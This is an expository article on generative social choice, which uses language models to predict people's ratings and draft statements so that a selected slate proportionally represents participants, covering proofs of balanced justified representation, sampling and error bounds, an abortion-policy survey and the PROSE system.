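# Generative social choice: using language models to extend voting theory

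## Voting on questions with no fixed list of answers

Generative social choice is a method for making collective decisions when the possible answers are free text and are not listed in advance. Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich proposed it in 2023. Participants describe their views in their own words. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, predicts what each participant would think of a given statement and drafts new statements. A voting rule then selects a slate of a few short drafts meant to represent everyone who took part.

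In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. It encouraged applicants to choose questions for which a yes or a no would be inadequate. The first sample question in its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), was how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to its user's tastes and preferences, and "what boundaries, if any, should exist in this process". One person might want an assistant that adapts its tone but never its facts. Another might accept any adaptation the user has asked for, unless the user is a child. A third might worry less about the user than about the effect on a country where every assistant agrees with its owner's politics. These answers don't sit on a single scale from less to more, and no organiser could have listed them all beforehand.

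OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, at least at first. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and OpenAI funded ten, including Fish and colleagues (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024).

### What voting theory needs before it can start

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Christian List's *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins the field's history with Nicolas de Condorcet, who noticed in the 18th century that majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose a third of a group prefers x to y to z, another third prefers y to z to x, and the last third prefers z to x to y. Then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x, so every option loses to another.

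In the 20th century Kenneth Arrow turned observations like this into a general approach. He listed five conditions that a fair method of combining preferences should meet and showed that no method meets them all when there are three or more alternatives. List suggests that Arrow's approach of stating a property and then proving which rules have it has had even more influence than his famous impossibility result. Fish and colleagues wanted to keep this kind of proof, which covers every possible pattern of votes, including patterns that no one thought to test.

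Voting theory starts from a set of alternatives that somebody has already fixed. This creates two problems for the question about assistants.

First, an option that nobody listed cannot win. Fish and colleagues illustrate this with the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, which they describe as a choice between the status quo and a clean break. Voters could not choose anything in between, however popular. The actual ballot was a little vaguer. Section 1 of the European Union Referendum Act 2015 allowed two answers, "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union", and the second set no terms. People who wanted to leave the Union could tick it whether they wanted to stay in its customs union or have no ties at all. If anything, this makes the example stronger, because the ballot kept the middle options from winning and left no record of how many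 people wanted them.

The other obstacle is that a vote gives information only about the options on the ballot. If someone had drafted a good compromise after the referendum, the ballots would not have shown who supported it, and finding out would have taken another vote. One extra vote is a nuisance, but a process that drafts and discards hundreds of sentences to reach a good one cannot ask every participant about every draft.

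### Electing statements as if they were candidates

Online platforms had already dealt with part of the first problem by letting participants write the options. On Polis, an open-source platform used by governments in many countries, anyone can submit a comment and agree or disagree with the comments they see. In Taiwan, a public consultation built on Polis led to new rules for ride-sharing services. But Polis collects far more comments than any official will read, so it has to select a few. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), Halpern, Kehne, Procaccia, Wüthrich and colleagues pointed out that selecting these comments is the same mathematical problem as electing a committee by approval votes. In such an election, each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, without ranking them, and a rule picks a committee of fixed size. On Polis, the comments are the candidates,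 and agreeing with a comment counts as approving it.

The obvious rule is to take the comments with the most approvals, and Polis's main list works roughly this way. This can leave out a large minority. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% agree with another, the first set can fill the entire list. To address this, Polis's developers added a second procedure that sorts participants into clusters of similar opinion and picks comments distinctive of each. Halpern and colleagues grant that this procedure has produced interesting results, but nobody had proved that it represents people fairly.

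In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) had already defined a property that could support such a proof. If n people choose k representatives, there is one representative for every n/k people. If a group of that size agrees on a candidate, it seems wrong to leave all of its members with no representative they approve of. Justified representation (JR) therefore requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve some common candidate, at least one of those voters approves of someone on the committee.

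Suppose twelve people are choosing three statements, so a group of four that agrees on a statement is large enough to be entitled to representation under JR. Eight people approve statements A, B and C, and the other four approve only D. Picking the three statements with the most approvals gives A, B and C, which violates JR because the four supporters of D get no statement they approve. The slate A, B and D satisfies JR.

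A simple procedure always finds a slate that satisfies JR. It chooses the statement with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the people who remain. In the example, it picks one of A, B and C, which satisfies the eight, and then D, which satisfies the four; any statement can fill the third place. To see why this works in general, suppose that after k rounds there is still a group of n/k people who agree on a statement and approve nothing on the slate. Their statement was available in every round with at least n/k supporters, so each statement chosen had at least as many. Each round therefore set aside at least n/k people, so the k rounds set aside all n people, which contradicts the assumption that the group remains.

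JR is a fairly weak requirement. In the example, it would allow A, D and a third statement that nobody likes, even though eight of the twelve people might reasonably expect two of the three places. Aziz and colleagues defined a stronger property, extended justified representation. A group twice as large that agrees on two candidates must contain someone who approves at least two members of the committee, a group three times as large that agrees on three must contain someone who approves at least three, and so on. But both properties are satisfied once a single member of the group approves enough members of the committee. If we add a statement F that only one of D's four supporters approves, the slate A, B, F satisfies both properties while D's other three supporters get nothing.

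Neither property helps a group smaller than n/k, which matters for the question about assistants. Collective Dialogues, another team in OpenAI's programme, found in every session a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to restrict what assistants may answer, and majority voting produced policies these people strongly disagreed with. With a slate of five statements, JR would have given them a claim to one only if they made up at least a fifth of the participants.

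Letting participants write the options also makes the second problem worse, because the list becomes too long for anyone to vote on. In the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 10.5 of them, or roughly 5%. Halpern and colleagues proved that if a platform decides in advance which comments to show to whom, the number of people it needs to guarantee JR can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the comments multiplies the people needed by about 2,000. Their solution was to show new participants the comments that looked promising based on earlier votes, which makes the number of people needed grow only slightly faster than the number of comments. This makes the problem manageable for a list of a few hundred comments, but the method can still only choose among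 statements that participants wrote.

### Two queries in place of a list

The procedure that guarantees JR only requires finding the statement with the most support among the people who don't yet have one, and identifying who approves it. With a fixed list of statements and a full set of votes, both can be done by counting. Fish and colleagues proposed keeping the procedure but using a language model for both steps, so that the candidates can be all the statements anyone could write.

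They call these requests queries. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how one participant would judge one statement, based on what that participant has written or how they have voted on other things. This deals with the second obstacle, since the statement can be one that did not exist when the participant answered. A generative query deals with the first obstacle by having the model write a new statement to satisfy as many people as possible in a given group or, in later versions, to best satisfy a stated number of them.

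Nobody can prove a theorem about what a language model will write, so Fish and colleagues split the work into two parts. They first assume that the model answers every query perfectly, and prove that the process then guarantees representation. They then measure how close a real model's answers come to that ideal.

*Generative Social Choice* describes its proofs as future-proof because they don't depend on any particular model. Researchers can substitute a better model and repeat the measurements without changing the proofs. The claim is fair, but the proofs assume perfect answers, and every real model's answers are slightly wrong. Those small errors might damage the slate a little or a lot. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) later narrowed this gap in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, with guarantees that still hold when the queries are answered only approximately right.

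Fish and colleagues also suggested a safeguard, "trust, but verify", that does not depend on the model's accuracy. When the stakes are high, the organisers should show participants the finished slate, let them vote on it and propose alternatives, and adopt it only if these real votes reveal no group with a justified complaint.

### How the paper changed

The paper has had several versions since 2023 that report different studies, so a result cited from "the generative social choice paper" may not appear in every version.

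The first version, from September 2023, used approval votes and aimed for both JR and the extended property. Instead of running a survey, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on two Polis discussions, about Seattle's minimum wage and about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and on a Reddit thread about global warming. They hid some of the participants' votes and had the model predict them. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. The model averaged 69% on the minimum wage. On Bowling Green it scored 57% when it had one comment and two votes per person, and 72% when it had three comments and twenty votes. That improvement is encouraging because the designers of a new process can ask participants for more information. The best score, 84%, came from the Reddit thread, but Reddit does not publish individual votes, so the researchers had to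 decide for themselves which statements each user would approve.

The model also did well at drafting, but the evidence is limited because no real person voted on the new statements. GPT-4 itself predicted who would approve them. By those predictions, its statements on the Reddit thread often drew more support than the most popular participant comment and rarely drew less, and the process for JR reached more people than the same procedure restricted to existing comments.

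To give a large group two or three statements it likes, the process for the extended property has to ask for a statement that suits the group and differs from those already on the slate. This failed because GPT-4 kept returning near-copies. The researchers noticed this by reading the output. They also saw that as they ruled out more statements, the predicted approval of new ones did not drop, though it eventually should have as the good ideas ran out. The theorem still holds, because it assumes a model that can tell a new statement from a reworded one, but the process as they ran it would have given a large group the same opinion several times.

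The November 2023 version instead introduced balanced justified representation (BJR), which requires each statement on the slate to represent an equal share of the participants, and removed the list of statements to avoid from its generative query. It also reported the first survey made for the purpose, on OpenAI's question about adapting chatbots to their users. A March 2025 revision replaced that survey with one on abortion policy. The paper was first formally published as a one-page entry in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on economics and computation. Procaccia's *Working Papers* list on procaccia.info now gives a 52-page article in the *Journal of the ACM*, volume 73, issue 2 (2026), as the version that supersedes it.

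## What can be proved about representation

The proofs in *Generative Social Choice* concern n participants, a slate of k statements, and every statement anyone could write on the topic. Participant i's utility for a statement α, written u_i(α), measures how accurately and completely α captures that person's whole view. In the abortion survey, utility was a rating from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The process can access these utilities only through queries.

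The discriminative query DISC(i, α) returns u_i(α), the rating that person i would give statement α. The generative query GEN(S, r) takes a group of people S and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within S is as high as possible. If S has 100 members and r is 20, the query returns the statement that some 20 members support most strongly, judged by the least enthusiastic of the 20. The other 80 members' ratings don't count. If r is 1, it returns the statement with the highest rating from any one person. If r is 100, it returns the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible, which tends to be something bland that nobody dislikes.

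### A fair share of the slate

As the example with twelve people showed, JR can leave a large group with too few places. Fish and colleagues give a smaller example, in which three people choose three statements. Persons 1 and 2 approve α and α′, and person 3 approves β and β′. The slate α, β, β′ satisfies JR, but it gives person 3 two of the three places and leaves persons 1 and 2 with one between them.

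Extended JR rules this slate out by adding up what each person gets from all the statements, but this favours vague statements. Fish and colleagues give an example, adapted here to chatbots. One person wants assistants to adapt their tone but never their facts, and another wants them to adapt however the user asks. Each rates a precise statement of their own view 3 and the other person's 0. There are also two bland statements, perhaps that personalization should be responsible and that users matter, which both people rate 2. If the slate has two places, the bland pair gives each person a total of 4 and the precise pair gives each a total of 3, so the precise pair fails extended JR, even though a reader would learn much more from it about what the two people think.

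BJR avoids both problems by representing each person through a single statement. A slate satisfies BJR if there is a way to assign every participant to one statement on it, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), that leaves no neglected group. Write ω(i) for the statement assigned to person i. A neglected group is a set S of at least n/k people for whom some statement α and some threshold ϑ exist such that

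- u_i(α) ≥ ϑ for every i in S, and
- u_i(ω(i)) < ϑ for every i in S.

With 100 people and five statements, this means there is no group of 20 people who would all rate the same statement α 5 or higher but each rate their assigned statement below 5. The statement α can be any statement, including one that nobody has written yet.

In the example with three people, each statement on the slate is assigned to one person, so the slate α, β, β′ leaves either person 1 or person 2 with a statement they don't approve. Since n/k is 1, that person alone counts as a neglected group. In the example with two people, each person is entitled to a statement, and only the slate of the two precise statements satisfies BJR.

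BJR implies JR, but neither BJR nor extended JR implies the other, and BJR sometimes accepts slates that extended JR rejects. Suppose six people choose four statements, and three of them agree on the same two. These three are half the group, so they should get two of the four places, but BJR accepts a slate with only one statement from their side, even if only two of them approve it. The third person has a fair complaint, but a neglected group must have at least 1.5 people in this example, so one person is too few.

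The protection for larger blocs is stronger than the definition suggests. If a bloc agrees on a statement at some level, fewer than n/k of its members can end up below that level, because n/k such members would themselves be a neglected group. With 100 people and five statements, a bloc of 60 can therefore have at most 19 members below the level it agreed on. However, BJR allows a bloc's statements to be similar or even identical. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), which turns JR and BJR into algorithms for selecting existing comments, adds a variant called DiverseBJR that also accounts for diversity.

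A stronger requirement would be that no n/k people all prefer the same other statement to the ones they got, but in some cases no slate meets it. In Fish and colleagues' counterexample, six people choose three statements and split into two trios, each with circular preferences like those in Condorcet's example. At least one trio gets no more than one of its own statements, and two of its three members prefer the same other statement to the ones they got. The common threshold ϑ in BJR weakens the requirement enough that some slate always meets it.

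### Building the slate one statement at a time

The process that Fish and colleagues call Process 1 repeats the same steps k times:

1. Ask GEN(S, n/k) for a statement, where S is everyone who does not yet have one.
2. Add the statement to the slate.
3. Use DISC to predict how each person in S would rate it, assign it to the n/k people with the highest ratings, and take them out of S.

Take six people, two places on the slate, and three possible statements with these ratings:

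| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Here n/k is 3, so the query compares third-highest ratings, which are 5 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. The process picks A and removes persons 1, 2 and 3. Among the other three people, the third-highest rating is 0 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so it picks C. Everyone ends up with a statement they rate 4 or higher.

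Of the slates that can be made from these statements, only A and C together satisfy BJR. Any slate without A neglects persons 1, 2 and 3, who all rate A at least 5, and any slate without C neglects the other three. A search for one consensus statement would pick B, because it is the only one that nobody rates below 3. Average ratings wouldn't reveal that such a choice neglects people, since A and B both average 3.

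Process 1 always satisfies BJR, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose it left a neglected group, whose members all rate some statement α′ at ϑ or higher but were all assigned statements they rate below ϑ. Everyone leaves S eventually. At the start of the round in which the first member of the group left, the whole group was still in S, so at least n/k people in S rated α′ at ϑ or higher. The generative query could have returned α′, so the statement it did return must have had an n/k-th highest rating of at least ϑ. The n/k people who left in that round therefore all rated their assigned statement at ϑ or higher. They included a member of the neglected group, which contradicts the assumption.

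This argument covers every statement anyone could write. With 100 people and five statements, the process takes only five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones. Only the order of the ratings matters, so relabelling the scale from 0–6 to 1–100 would not change the result. But the process compares ratings between people, so someone who never gives a 6 looks harder to please than they are.

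The proof guarantees little for people who agree with nobody. The last n/k people are grouped together only because they are left over, and they get the best statement for that group. If C did not exist in the example, persons 4, 5 and 6 would get B, and BJR would be satisfied because they would have nothing better in common.

### When the population does not fit in one query

In the first round, the generative query has to take every participant into account. A language model therefore needs a prompt with enough information about each person to predict what they would think of any statement. Fish and colleagues estimate that this can easily take hundreds of tokens per person (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The GPT-4o model they used accepts 128,000 tokens at once, which is enough for about 400 people at 300 tokens each.

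Running many queries on smaller groups may not get around this. If each query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, no process can guarantee even JR, however many queries it makes. For 100 people and five statements, that limit is 16 people. Imagine one popular statement that everyone approves and, for every possible group of 16, a niche statement that only those 16 approve. A query about any 16 people can correctly return their niche statement, because no other statement could please them more. Five such statements reach at most 80 people. At least 20 people therefore approve nothing on the slate, although they all approve the popular statement, and 20 people are enough for a claim under JR.

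Queries that cover n/k people are large enough in principle. The process can query every possible group of that size and keep the best result, which is the same result that a query on the whole population would return. But this is impractical with even 100 people, who can form about 5 × 10^20 different groups of 20.

Fish and colleagues also prove that some exponential growth in the number of queries is unavoidable. If each query covers n/8 people, no process can guarantee JR, and so none can guarantee BJR, with fewer than (2/k)e^(n/(12k)) generative queries. This bound adds nothing for a slate of five, because an eighth of the population is below the 16% limit and no number of queries is enough. The bound matters for longer slates, and with eight statements it is about 1,000 queries for 800 people and about 4.3 million for 1,600.

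Small queries rarely reveal which statements are popular. For 1,600 people and eight statements, the proof assumes that everyone has been randomly divided into four camps of about 400, unknown to the process, and that each camp has a statement all its members approve. Any 100 people also have niche statements that only they approve. A query about 200 people will usually include about 50 from each camp, so a niche statement that pleases 100 of them beats every camp's statement. The process can discover a camp's statement only through a query that includes twice the expected number of people from that camp, which almost never happens. Eight niche statements reach at most 800 people, so at least 800 are left unrepresented. At least 200 of those belong to the same camp, which is enough to deserve one of the eight statements.

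### Sampling from a large population

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are contrived. The examples require a huge number of statements, each appealing to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. A statement that pleases both a committed socialist and a committed libertarian will usually please some people in between.

The VC dimension, a standard measure from machine learning theory, makes this idea precise. It is the size d of the largest group of people in which, for every subset, there is a statement that exactly the people in that subset rate above some threshold. If opinions lie on a line from left to right and people rate statements by how close they are to their own views, d is 2. With two people, a statement can please both, neither, or either one alone, but with three, no statement can please the two at the ends without also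 pleasing the one in the middle. If opinions vary along three such axes, d is 4.

When d is finite, a random sample can be used in place of the full population. Process 2 draws a fresh sample in each round and runs the generative query only on the sampled people who don't yet have a statement. It still uses discriminative queries on everyone, but each one concerns a single person, so it fits easily in a prompt.

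The process leaves a margin for sampling error. For five statements, it looks for a statement supported by 19% of the sample, where Process 1 would need 20% of the population, and then assigns it to only 18% of the population. If the sample is accurate to within one percentage point for every statement at once, a statement supported by 20% of the population will have at least 19% support in the sample and so will qualify. The statement chosen will have the support of at least 18% of the population. After five rounds, 10% of people are left over, too few to form a neglected group, and the process can assign them to any statement that has room.

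The sample size that guarantees this accuracy, with a probability of failure of at most δ, is

t = O(k⁴(d + log(k/δ))),

where the O means "up to a constant factor". The formula does not contain n, so the same sample would do for a city or a continent. Fish and colleagues conclude that the process can scale to a national audience even with a limited prompt length.

This is hard to accept for current models because the required sample is so large. With k = 5, d = 4 and a failure probability δ of one in a million, k⁴(d + log(k/δ)) is about 12,000. The proof multiplies this by 16, giving about 194,000 people, and then by an unevaluated constant that makes the sample larger still. At 300 tokens per person, even 12,000 people would need a prompt of 3.6 million tokens. The process also queries everyone when the population is less than twice the sample, so the theorem offers nothing new for populations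 below several hundred thousand.

Worst-case bounds like this are often pessimistic, and later work gives some reason to think this one is. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) studies a simpler problem, in which the candidates are listed and each sampled voter fills in a complete approval ballot. With m candidates, about k⁴ log(m/δ) ballots are enough, ignoring smaller factors, and some elections need on the order of k³ to satisfy JR. Kehne also found that fewer ballots were needed on real voting data and for slightly weaker goals.

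Stronger assumptions about opinions also help. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, represent each person and each response by a list of numbers and assume that these lists determine the ratings. When the lists are short, the sample the method needs does not depend on the size of the population or the slate, but the guarantee is approximate. The method selects from the answers of simulated individuals instead of composing new statements, partly because generative queries require too many language model calls to run while a user waits.

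### Guarantees when the model makes mistakes

These guarantees assume that the model answers every query perfectly. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects that trusting the model to find the best statement may give it a new kind of control over the agenda. The objection is reasonable, because if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of view, even a perfectly fair selection rule will have no statements expressing that view to choose from.

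Boehmer and colleagues prove guarantees that depend on how large the model's errors are. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit of B words for the whole slate. With n participants, each in effect controls B/n words. If 100 people share 200 words, 20 people can claim a 40-word statement and five can claim a 10-word one. This helps small minorities, such as the people in the Collective Dialogues sessions who opposed restrictions on what assistants may answer.

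Their generative query also differs. Given a group, a rating level and a word limit, it returns the statement within the limit that the most members rate at that level or higher. The algorithm starts at the top rating and tries every length. It adds a statement that has enough supporters for its length, and moves down a level when it can find no more such statements.

Boehmer and colleagues also prove that, under word budgets, BJR implies a form of extended JR if any two statements can be joined into one that uses no more words than the two together and gives everyone at least the sum of their ratings. They consider this assumption natural because texts can be placed one after the other. It can't fully hold on a fixed rating scale, because two statements that someone gives the top rating would have to combine into one rated above the top.

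Four parameters describe the errors. The δ here has nothing to do with the probability of failure in the sampling result.

- β: a predicted rating can be wrong by up to β levels in either direction.
- γ: the statement that the model writes has at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would have.
- δ: those supporters may rate it up to δ levels lower than the level requested.
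- μ: given a limit of x words, the model only has to match the best statement of μx words. Boehmer and colleagues added this parameter because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

With these errors, the algorithm guarantees (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR. Under this guarantee, a group has a valid complaint only if it is at least 1/(γμ) times the normal size and every member's assigned statement falls more than 2β + δ levels short of the level the group could have agreed on.

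The prediction error β counts twice because it can weaken the result at two steps. Suppose a group could agree on a statement at level ϑ. The model may write one that its supporters rate only ϑ − δ, and their predicted ratings may be β lower still, so the algorithm may not add this statement until it has lowered its threshold to ϑ − δ − β. At that threshold, it also accepts other statements with the same predicted rating, and their true ratings may be another β lower.

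If β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.8, which sounds fairly accurate, the permitted loss is three levels and a group must be 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times the normal size to be protected. If a statement would normally need 20 supporters out of 100, only groups of 32 or more have a guarantee. Even if everyone in such a group agreed that one statement captured their views "excellently" (5 on the scale from the abortion survey), the guarantee would hold as long as a single member got a statement that did so "moderately" (2). A group whose best common statement rates 3 has no protection, because three levels below that is the bottom of the scale.

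Better guarantees have to come mostly from better models, because improving the algorithm could not help much. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ, or a group-size factor of (1/μ) · |W|/(|W|γ + 1) or lower, where |W| is the number of statements on the slate. With five statements and the same errors, this factor is 1.25, while their algorithm achieves 1.56. The gap closes as the slate gets longer.

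Typical results may be better than the worst case. Boehmer and colleagues simulated 60 people with random opinions on five issues, a setting in which a computer can find the perfect answer to every query and then add errors to it. With perfect answers, their algorithm never violated the exact property in 100 runs. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, it violated the property in 45 runs, though by much less than the theorem allows. Average utility from assigned statements fell only from 4.49 to 4.26, but the worst-represented people lost more, with utility at the tenth percentile falling from 1.51 to 0.98.

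To apply the theorem to a real model, researchers have to know the size of its errors. They can test β by comparing predictions with people's actual ratings, but β is the largest error for any person and any statement, while the error of 0.93 levels that Fish and colleagues measured is an average. γ is harder to test because it compares the model's statement with the best one that anyone could have written. Finding a statement with more support shows that γ is below 1, but a better statement may exist even if nobody finds it.

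## Comparisons with other methods: the abortion survey and PROSE

The theorems are useful only if a real model can answer the two queries well. Fish and colleagues implemented both queries with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and tested the whole process in a survey on abortion policy. Boehmer and colleagues later built PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, which works from whatever text people have already written. Both teams compared their slates with slates that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt. This comparison matters because a single prompt is far cheaper and is what most organisers would try first.

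### Predicting ratings

Each participant in the abortion survey answered four open questions, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements from 0 to 6, with a reason for each rating. To predict how a participant would rate a new statement, Fish and colleagues show GPT-4o that person's answers as a half-finished questionnaire and ask it to fill in the next rating. The model gives each possible single-digit reply a probability, and the query returns the average weighted by those probabilities, so 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4 becomes 4.6. Fractions make ties rarer, which helps when the process has to pick exactly 20 people for a statement.

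To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of each participant's five ratings at a time, which gave 500 predictions for 100 people. The average error was 0.93 on the seven-point scale. Since only the order of the ratings affects the process, they also checked how often the model ordered pairs of predictions correctly when the true ratings differed. It did so for 86.7% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was still 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, so the model's accuracy did not come only from predicting higher ratings for popular statements.

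This test was easier than it looks from the results, because two of the five examples were pro-choice statements whose ratings had a correlation of 0.88. When the researchers hid one of those ratings, the model still had the rating of a very similar statement. The process has the same advantage whenever a new statement resembles an example. We learn less from the test about how well GPT-4o predicts reactions to an unusual statement.

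### Writing statements

Fish and colleagues first tried to answer the generative query with a single GPT-4o prompt, but the statements hardly changed with r, the number of people who should support them. Some statements in early tests also took no position, including one that merely called abortion "a sensitive and controversial topic".

The query combines two tasks, finding r people who could agree and writing something they would agree on. GPT-4o was poor at finding the people and good at the writing, and Boehmer and colleagues ran into the same problem. The solution was to leave the grouping to a standard clustering algorithm:

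1. GPT-4o summarises each participant's answers as a list of short points.
2. The program picks 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rates how well each one fits each participant. Every participant is now a list of 50 numbers, and people with similar lists should have similar views.
3. The clustering algorithm forms groups of similar people. Some groups have n/k members (20 in this survey), and others consist of five or ten people with views close to those of a randomly chosen participant.
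4. For each group, GPT-4o writes a statement meant to please the least satisfied member as much as possible. The prompt tells it to leave out anything on which the members fundamentally disagree.
5. The discriminative query predicts how everyone still without a statement would rate each draft, and the process keeps the draft with the highest r-th highest rating. Unused drafts from earlier rounds compete as well.

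The small groups are there because five people can usually agree on something more specific than twenty can. Two of the five statements on the final slate came from groups of ten.

To test the writing step, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared GPT-4o's statements with the participants' own. Participants preferred the generated statement to a random peer's 74.5% of the time. In 61.1% of groups, a single generated statement had a higher minimum rating than any of the four participants' statements, compared with an expected 20% if generated statements were no better than the participants'. The best of four generated statements did so in 79.0% of groups, but this improvement is smaller than it looks because the expected rate also rises, to 50%.

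All of these ratings came from the discriminative query rather than from participants, so GPT-4o was rating its own writing, and the same ratings determined which of four drafts was best. This also weakens the comparison with Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, whose *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans With Diverse Preferences* (2022) was the main earlier work on writing consensus statements. Their model's statements beat those of peers 78% of the time, while GPT-4o reached 87.2% on a similar measure. Their figure is based on real people's ratings, but each of their statements was the best of 16 attempts, whereas GPT-4o's result did not rely on such selection. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal.

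### The abortion survey

The survey ran on 8 and 9 August 2024 on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Fish and colleagues recruited two samples of 110 US residents each. In each sample, they excluded answers that a chatbot seemed to have written or that showed almost no effort, and kept 100 people who together matched the population by gender and 2020 vote. The generation sample supplied the opinions, and the validation sample rated the finished statements.

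Three of the five statements say that abortion should be legal and is a woman's decision. One says it should be illegal in most cases. The last opposes abortion as birth control but would allow it when the mother's life is in danger, or early in a pregnancy caused by rape or incest. It also calls for more education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. This split is close to national opinion, since 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2024 that abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

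For the rival slate, GPT-4o read the written answers of all 100 people in the generation sample and produced five statements at once. The validation sample rated all ten statements in random order. For each slate, the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

| | Slate from the process | Slate from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
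| People rating it "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| People rating it "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People rating it below "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest dissatisfied coalition | 5 | 9 |

The process did slightly better than the rival method on every measure. Its mean was 0.16 points higher, and it put 84 people at "excellently" or better, compared with 78. The rival method's mean was already 5.15 out of 6, which left little room to improve. Each method produced only one slate, and Fish and colleagues give no significance test for the difference, so a second run might have come out differently.

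The single prompt was also at a disadvantage because it called for five different beliefs, each worded so that as many people as possible would agree, but not for a proportional slate. GPT-4o therefore wrote two pro-choice statements, while the process wrote three. That probably explains the coalition of nine, which formed around pro-choice statements from the other slate. A prompt that called for proportionality might have narrowed the gap.

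The rival slate was arguably more informative in one respect. One of its statements would allow abortion up to a certain point in pregnancy and restrict it afterwards. About eight people in the generation sample liked an example statement of this kind best, too few to be entitled to a statement under BJR, and the process's slate did not include one. The three pro-choice statements in the process's slate are so alike that every group in the validation sample rated them about the same. A reader of that slate would learn roughly how many people hold the main view, but the second and third statements add almost nothing to the first.

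The last row of the table is the closest the survey comes to testing BJR. A dissatisfied coalition is like a neglected group, but it can be any size and it prefers a statement from the other slate. It would need 20 members to violate BJR, so both slates pass easily. But the survey compared each slate with only five alternatives, and BJR covers every statement anyone could write. The survey could not have found 20 people who would have preferred a sixth alternative. The theorem also concerns the people whose opinions went into the process, and they never saw the finished slate. The validation sample instead provides good evidence that the slate suits the wider public, which is perhaps more useful.

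### PROSE

A survey like this takes each participant about 26 minutes. PROSE needs only some text from each person and a limit on the total number of words, without example ratings or set questions. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models overrate short, generic statements, so PROSE combines two scores in its predictions. One score measures how much the person would agree with the statement. The other measures how much of the person's own detail the statement includes, and PROSE subtracts up to one point when detail is missing.

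The researchers ran PROSE on four sets of texts. Three consist of 80 online drug reviews each, two sets about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug, with a limit of 160 words per slate. The fourth contains comments by 41 people from the Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, with a limit of 164 words. PROSE had four competitors:

- a version of PROSE that picks five statements of any length, which is close to the original method;
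- a clustering method that writes one statement per cluster, with a word limit that depends on the cluster's size;
- a single GPT-4o prompt that includes everyone's texts and asks for a proportional slate;
- the same prompt without the texts, so that GPT-4o has to guess what people think.

The table gives the mean rating of people's assigned statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The figure in brackets is the share of 100 test statements that violated the word-budget version of BJR.

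| Method | Birth control, balanced | Birth control, imbalanced | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt, with texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
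| One prompt, without texts | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE has the highest mean and the fewest violations in every column. It leads the single prompt with texts by 0.48 to 0.77 points, several times the gap in the abortion survey, even though this prompt did ask for proportionality. Clustering writes its statements with the same prompt as PROSE, so PROSE's lead of 0.28 to 0.75 points over it must come from how PROSE searches for groups and selects among drafts. Two of the sixteen comparisons of means are not significant at the 5% level. Both are on the weight-loss drug, against the five-statement version (p = 0.224) and the prompt without texts (p = 0.053). On that drug, GPT-4o did better without the reviews than with them.

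The biggest weakness is that no person rated any of these slates. GPT-4o again did the judging, this time with a longer prompt that makes it reason step by step before scoring. Boehmer and colleagues checked both this judge and PROSE's own predictions against real votes by 51 Polis users. In 84% of cases, each gave higher average scores to comments the user had voted for than to those they had voted against. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.13 across users, which the researchers take as a sign that the judge is independent of PROSE. That is a fair reading, but two accurate measures of the same opinions would normally agree more, so at least one is probably quite noisy.

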